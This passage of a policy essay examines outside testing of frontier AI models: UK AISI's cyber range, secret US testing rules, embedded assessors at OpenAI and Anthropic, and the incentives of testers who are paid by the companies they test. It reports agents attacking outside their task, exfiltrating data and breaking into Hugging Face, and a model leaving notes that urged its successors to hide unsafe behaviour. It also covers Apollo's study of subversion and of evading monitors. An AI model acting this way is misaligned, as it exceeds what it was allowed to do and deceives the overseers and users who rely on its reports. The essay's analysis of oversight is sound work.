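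UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It had accepted the risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough. Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute's security staff noticed the activity three days after it began, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. The staff detected the activity far faster than Anthropic discovered the January break-in, but they did so through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

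These cases give little reason to think that public ownership makes dangerous testing safe. UK AISI lacked tight control of the network, monitoring during the test and a check that the task could be solved as intended. Anthropic's tests lacked at least the first of these. A private firm or a university would also need all three. Every organisation that holds a model without safeguards is another place where such an accident can happen, which is a good reason to limit the most dangerous tests to a few testers.

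### The British network test

UK AISI's most striking result came in December 2026, from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no planted route for the attacker. A model's only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research section.

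OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut one more short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be surprising if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%.

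The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and no security team, human or automated, responded to alarms. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most company networks today, didn't depend on cloud services. A fault in the router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. The result shows what the models can do once they have a foothold in a hardened network where nobody responds to alarms. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside or escape a competent security team. But the institute thinks the models would have done better with bigger budgets, better tools or human help. After the July incident, it ran these tests with the internet off.

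A developer would have had less reason to publish this result, and few private firms could have brought in the country's cybersecurity agency to check the design. But tests like this can quickly become too easy. UK AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models went from never passing to never failing in one generation, so the test gave little warning of the change, and telling future models apart will require a harder version.

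### CAISSI and the secret framework

CAISSI tests models before and after release, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre, then called CAISI, said when it announced the May 2026 agreements that they allow work in classified settings and that experts from across government may take part. It seemed the obvious place to run any larger programme of government testing.

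The June order instead gave the most important new job to the NSA. The agency sets the classified benchmarks and decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The government can also help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thought the arrangement might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

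There are good reasons to involve the NSA in testing, since it knows a great deal about hacking and can protect secrets. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it may value a model's hacking ability for reasons a safety tester would not share. Its classified results are also of little use to other testers.

Even the programme's rules are secret. In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it didn't release the document, the testing measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 relevant documents, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"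 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The government refused despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government relied on three exemptions in the freedom of information law, covering classified material, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations or legal advice. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because they could help people attack computers. There is a much weaker case for hiding who runs a test, which risks it covers and what happens after a bad result. The exemption for deliberations also seems ill-suited to a document the White House had called final.

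Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every developer alike, or how voluntary the programme is. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet two think tanks that seldom agree about regulation see a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the government produced no report of an expert-led evaluation when it restricted access to two Anthropic models in June.

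### Conflicts of interest inside government

A government tester has no model to sell, but it works for a government that has other interests. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the industry's main point of contact in the American government, and its agreements are also meant to inform officials about international competition in AI. An official who finds a serious fault in a leading American model may therefore have to report it to people whose job is to keep American companies ahead.

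Governments have faced this conflict before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe until Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996. Senior FAA managers still overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour two decades later, so removing the conflict from an agency's legal mandate is only a partial safeguard.

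Political pressure on CAISSI has been more direct. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. According to press accounts cited by Tom's Hardware, officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the administration. A tester's links to a developer are a fair concern, but if past employment disqualifies people even after they give up their shares, the government will rule out many people who know how to do the work. His successor left after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

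Being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people argue, but the same officials could then withhold the money or suppress a finding. The centre had already stopped publishing its research. At the time of the May agreements it also had no permanent basis in law, which made it easy to reorganise. Giving the centre a director with a fixed term, a budget that Congress sets for several years and a legal duty to publish would offer some protection. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre, perhaps because it wants competent testing, because it prefers one federal tester to many state ones, or for both reasons.

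UK AISI has similar but milder conflicts of interest. It belongs to the government department also responsible for growing Britain's technology industry. It lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating. Even so, in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI kept working with the institute at least up to the network test, which is some evidence that voluntary cooperation can continue after an unfavourable finding.

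### Researchers without an invitation

Developers and government institutes choose what they look for, and neither can foresee every way hundreds of millions of people will use a model. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, and many co-authors argued in 2025 that in-house evaluation is therefore not enough. They wanted AI companies to copy the software industry, where outsiders routinely look for security holes and companies have procedures for receiving their reports.

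A case from 2023 shows what such researchers can contribute. A team that included Google DeepMind employees found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then began to warn some users who tried the trick that they might be breaking its terms of use.

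Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety researchers have to make such attempts to test those safeguards. The company can close a researcher's account, and researchers in the United States may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. The image generator Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could produce near-copies of film stills.

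Longpre and his co-authors made three proposals. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and says how serious it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security holes, and would offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow published rules. A shared centre would pass reports to everyone affected. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves users of the others exposed.

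Criminals might call themselves researchers. A well-written safe harbour can deal with most of this if it depends on what people do rather than what they say they intended. It could protect someone who tests their own account and reports a flaw promptly, and exclude anyone who keeps stolen data or attacks a third party. The 2026 incidents make the drafting harder, because a researcher's agent might attack a third party without being told to. It would be reasonable to protect only researchers who had isolated the agent properly. The June order also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI. Honest researchers therefore have more reason to want protection in law, which a developer can't withdraw when it dislikes a finding.

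A more practical objection is that somebody has to read the reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports after receiving a flood of worthless ones written with AI. A standard form would let a shared centre reject reports that nobody can reproduce, but the centre would need staff to check them. Developers should probably pay for those staff, since they benefit from the free testing.

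Even with full legal protection, uninvited researchers would mostly see a model after release and with its safeguards on, so they can't replace testing before release. But they are better placed to find how a product fails in ordinary use, and because there are so many of them, one may try something no official tester thought of.

### Sharing one model

OpenAI, the commercial tester Irregular and the government-run UK AISI have all tested GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability. Before the release, OpenAI said its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety framework that includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets unaided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on its easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on its hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved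 any challenge in its most difficult group. UK AISI then found that GPT-6 Astra passed every completed run of a test that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

The British result on its own suggests a sudden leap, while Irregular's suggests a large improvement with clear limits. The two organisations tested the same ability by different methods. Having both run Irregular's challenges under the same settings would have been less useful, except to check for mistakes.

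For rare behaviour, however, repeating the same test can be valuable if testers pool their records. In UK AISI's July exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its task in one of 35 runs. If that is its true rate, a tester who runs the exercise five times has about an 87% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If seven testers each run it five times, the chance that none of them sees a problem falls to about 36%. Most of that advantage would disappear if each tester reported only that its own runs had gone well, because nobody would know whether the runs were comparable.

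Testers could share the work by keeping a common register for each model. Before testing begins, they would list the risks, name one organisation to lead on each, and mark the few tests that a second team should repeat. The developer would give everyone the same version of the model and record any later change to it. Each lead would file its settings, number of runs and logs, with dangerous details restricted to people who need them. Testers could see from the register which risks had no lead. In the chemical-weapons case, they might see that three groups had tested the model's written knowledge but nobody had tested whether novices could use that knowledge.

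Governments already run some tests. In a joint exercise in July 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The British and American institutes have tested several models together, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body could also keep a pool of private testers and appoint them based on their expertise.

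A public institute is the obvious choice to keep the register because developers already give it early access to their models. In the United States, keeping a complete register would be difficult while the NSA's part of the testing stays secret. A university group deciding how to spend its grant can't tell, for example, whether the agency has already tested a model for attacks on power grids. The government could publish which risks it has tested for, with the date and model version for each test, without revealing the test questions.

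## What must outside testers be allowed to see and publish?

Readers may learn very little about a model's dangers from an accurate report by outside testers if the developer controls what the testers can see and publish. Suppose a developer invites chemists to check whether its model would help a novice make a weapon. It can have them test the model's written knowledge and leave out the study of novices. It can give them only five days, or a version of the model that refuses most chemistry questions. It can keep them from talking to the engineer who knows that the chemistry filter works badly in Portuguese. Once they have written their report, it can cut the figures and leave the conclusion, or delay publication until a newer model has replaced the one they tested.

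Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Those contracts give developers substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

It matters when outsiders test a model and which version they see. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor; many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model; and models increasingly recognise tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoided part of the problem because several companies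 supplied their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them. But each company still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading every audit by how far readers can rely on it, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
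|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it taken on trust from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence, though a skilled deception might escape notice | No |
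| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The top level is so demanding because the auditor would have to solve the completeness problem. To rule out a secret training run, for example, the auditor would need a record of what all the company's chips had done and a way to check that the record was complete.

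The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work and influence if companies accepted their recommendations. But the scale also limits what those groups can claim, because a tester who has spent six weeks with a few models can't honestly vouch for the company, however good the work.

### The promises of 2026

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has addressed, though the two groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI received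 a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

That July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

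On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. As a first step, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors and give them access like an employee's. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to less when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump unveiled that month. OpenAI says it committed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could keep that promise without letting outsiders see anything like what its employees see.

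On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessment. The company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, built from specific claims that evidence can test, that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. OpenAI said assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. It also said developers should have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

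### The three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

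In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still working out its policies. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says that senior people knew this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end that access but it didn't, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking a story to the press.

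The letter is the researchers' own defence, and OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but these dismissals could make outside testing harder even if they were justified. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR. An engineer who reads that and doesn't know exactly what the company objected to will probably tell the next assessor as little as possible.

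The letter asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. It also warned that the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outsiders' access. OpenAI did not end that work, and five weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR, though one narrower in scope than METR had proposed.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scoping, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The testers' announcements give most of the detail about how these protocols work in practice.

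Apollo Research has the most fully described agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

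OpenAI and Apollo scoped the work by agreeing on four claims for Apollo to test:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence that there were none.

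Apollo can also draw only limited conclusions about internal use, because its access covers only agreed models and periods. Suppose it read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random and found no attempt at subversion. It could then say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. In a collection as large as the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched after its own incidents, there could still be up to about 144,000 attempts. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, Apollo couldn't make that calculation. To say that models had never attempted subversion, it would need to search everything with a method it trusted.

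OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but nearly everything about training a frontier model is also intellectual property, so how much it limits OpenAI will depend on how OpenAI applies that exception. Transluce's terms include a partial safeguard. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

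The testers work on site, and in Transluce's case OpenAI provides the devices and the computing. This makes secrets harder to leak or steal, but presumably the raw evidence also stays with OpenAI when the testers leave. If another scientist later questions their analysis, the testers may be unable to rerun it.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, for instance over a redaction, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. These options matter because the contact may have little power to overrule a colleague. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it still belongs to the organisation being assessed, and the published terms mention no outside arbitrator.

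The strictest terms cover conversations with employees. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI first. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming it.

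Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks, a training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. If Apollo's agreed access covers the reward records, it can use them to confirm the engineer's account and report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the account. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

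The case for attestation is reasonable. Employees can be mistaken or bitter, and a misunderstood remark could end up in a report as a finding. OpenAI's lawyers may also have worried about litigation, since California sued the company in the week of the announcement over loss-of-control incidents. But financial auditors check what employees tell them against documents, and they don't need the company's permission to use the result. Apollo could do much the same if it had wide enough access to the records.

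OpenAI also requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest and sets cooling-off periods, which restrict how soon someone can move between related jobs. Companies worry that an assessor will take secrets to a rival, while the public has more reason to worry about assessors who hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before OpenAI hired him. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. A company has good reason to run security checks on people who will see its unreleased models, but it could also use a veto over individuals to exclude the toughest testers.

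Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one covering the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A responsible disclosure period also gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

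Transluce accepted a broader restriction. Its team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model, the committee can act on it, but the public might not learn about it.

### Employee-like access

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR has more freedom but a narrower subject. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which the model learns from rewards for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. In October, METR had proposed that outside investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement was less extensive than that proposal.

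Goodfire's role looks more like consulting, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

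Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who in her view matter because they tell investigators what they have missed. None of the assessors could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say over much of the investigation and set different terms for each assessor.

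OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides have a point, but they judge the agreements against different baselines. Outsiders are getting much more access than they did before. Apollo will have 24 person-months inside the company, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site. But this is still much less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has probably met its commitment under the Accord, as Mowshowitz says, but it hasn't yet kept Altman's promise of 12 September.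 The lack of standards doesn't explain this shortfall, because Altman made that promise without them and Anthropic had already gone further.

### What Anthropic has put in place

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

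Anthropic's outside testers fall into three tiers. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier and in October was the only tester there, though Accenture is also due to work inside Anthropic.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
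|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can see | Material on four claims, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see |
| Contact with employees | Approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | Approved researchers | Encouraged across the company |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
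| What testers can say about removals | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | What kind of material it was, and whether removing it was justified |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but a bank can't legally send its inspectors away, and they report to an authority that can punish it. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could presumably withdraw. Still, Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's on almost every point that affects what a tester can find and publish.

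### A report without most of its evidence

METR conducted its largest published investigation of Anthropic under older, less generous terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training and computing power, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

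Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's reasoning. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this very little weight, partly because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

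Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion from public data. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe. They are also why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

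Much of the supporting evidence is missing from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to the report it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of what might slow future progress. METR could say that it had seen no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, and that it wasn't confident about this, but readers can't check its reasoning.

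METR did keep the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right well, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, it would not have been allowed to tell readers either of those things.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

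The safety argument is plausible, since competitors would probably copy any published technique that doubled the pace of research. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business while it prepares to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more for any given redaction. Anthropic did let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

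### When access produces evidence

METR had better access than almost any previous outside tester, but the public still has to take much of its report on trust. "Access Is Not Evidence", a Brookings article, makes this argument. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already made a fuller version of it in September.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help write standards. Everyone could also judge the testers,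 which is hard when they publish only a verdict, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether they investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

The last point is the strongest, and it applies to METR too. Its staff may have judged the redacted evidence correctly. But METR says that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it, so the views of other experts are especially valuable.

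Cotra's argument partly conflicts with Apollo's approach of testing four agreed claims. Agreeing on claims in advance gives both sides something definite to argue about and makes it harder for the developer to say afterwards that the tester investigated the wrong thing. But a tester working from agreed claims may miss a danger that nobody listed. Apollo's claims are broad enough to allow unexpected findings, while METR's freedom to choose its questions at OpenAI applies to only one training run. A sensible agreement would reserve part of the tester's time, perhaps a quarter, for questions the developer hasn't approved.

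Outside testers sometimes need time or staff more urgently than they need further access. The Hugging Face investigators had more material than they could read. Another month or three more people might help a team in that position more than another database would. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists both too few resources and too little access among the things that could cause embedded assessments to achieve little.

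McCandlish's objection shows that testers can't publish everything, but outsiders can still check evidence that isn't made public. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with a few auditors on site under strict confidentiality, and giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic could have let a second group, with no ties to METR, read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. This would have given competitors no roadmap, and readers would have had two independent judgements to rely on.

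The case for redaction also depends on the evidence. A technique that speeds up training is dangerous to publish because others can use it, but the number of times a model tried to deceive its developers, or the share of transcripts a tester could search, is mostly just embarrassing. Testers should be free to publish such embarrassing findings, along with their terms of access, the requests the company refused and a description of everything that was redacted. If the developer wants further redactions, it should have to get approval from someone it doesn't employ.

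## What happens when the tested company chooses and pays its tester?

When a company chooses and pays its tester, the tester may lose its next contract if it writes a critical report. Good access and the right to publish are of little use if the tester is afraid to use them. Auditors of factories, bonds and company accounts have worked this way for decades, so most of the evidence about how the arrangement affects reports comes from outside AI.

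### When honesty pays

Suppose a testing firm finds that a model gives novices real help with a chemical weapon. It can report this, or it can write that the results were inconclusive. The honest report may lose it the client, and the false one may bring a penalty if somebody finds out. In purely financial terms, the firm does better by being honest when:

chance of getting caught × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of the client's future work

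Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, while an honest one has a 50% chance of losing the testing firm a client whose future work is worth $2 million. Honesty then costs the firm $1 million on average, so the penalty for a false report has to be at least $20 million to deter it. Many testers don't have $20 million. A firm with $3 million in the bank can't lose much more than that, so threatening it with larger fines adds no deterrence.

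The calculation changes if someone else assigns the testers. In the table, which uses the same invented client, the chance of losing future work is 5% rather than zero because the company may still complain about a tester it dislikes.

| Who chooses the tester | Chance that honesty costs future work | Chance that a false report comes to light | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 50% | 5% | $20 million |
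| The company | 50% | 20% | $5 million |
| Someone else | 5% | 5% | $2 million |
| Someone else | 5% | 20% | $500,000 |

This leaves out conscience and professional pride, which probably keep many testers honest even when honesty loses them money. It also treats dishonesty as a deliberate lie. A tester who wants to keep a client is more likely to choose the milder of two defensible wordings, or to stop looking for problems a day early, than to lie. Nobody could prove that such a report was false, so no penalty would deter it. Taking the choice of tester away from the company would still help, because the tester would have less reason to be lenient.

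### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody could compare TÜV, the certifier in the breast-implant scandal, with a similar inspector that had no fee at stake, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made that kind of comparison. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, much less than taking the measurements cost.

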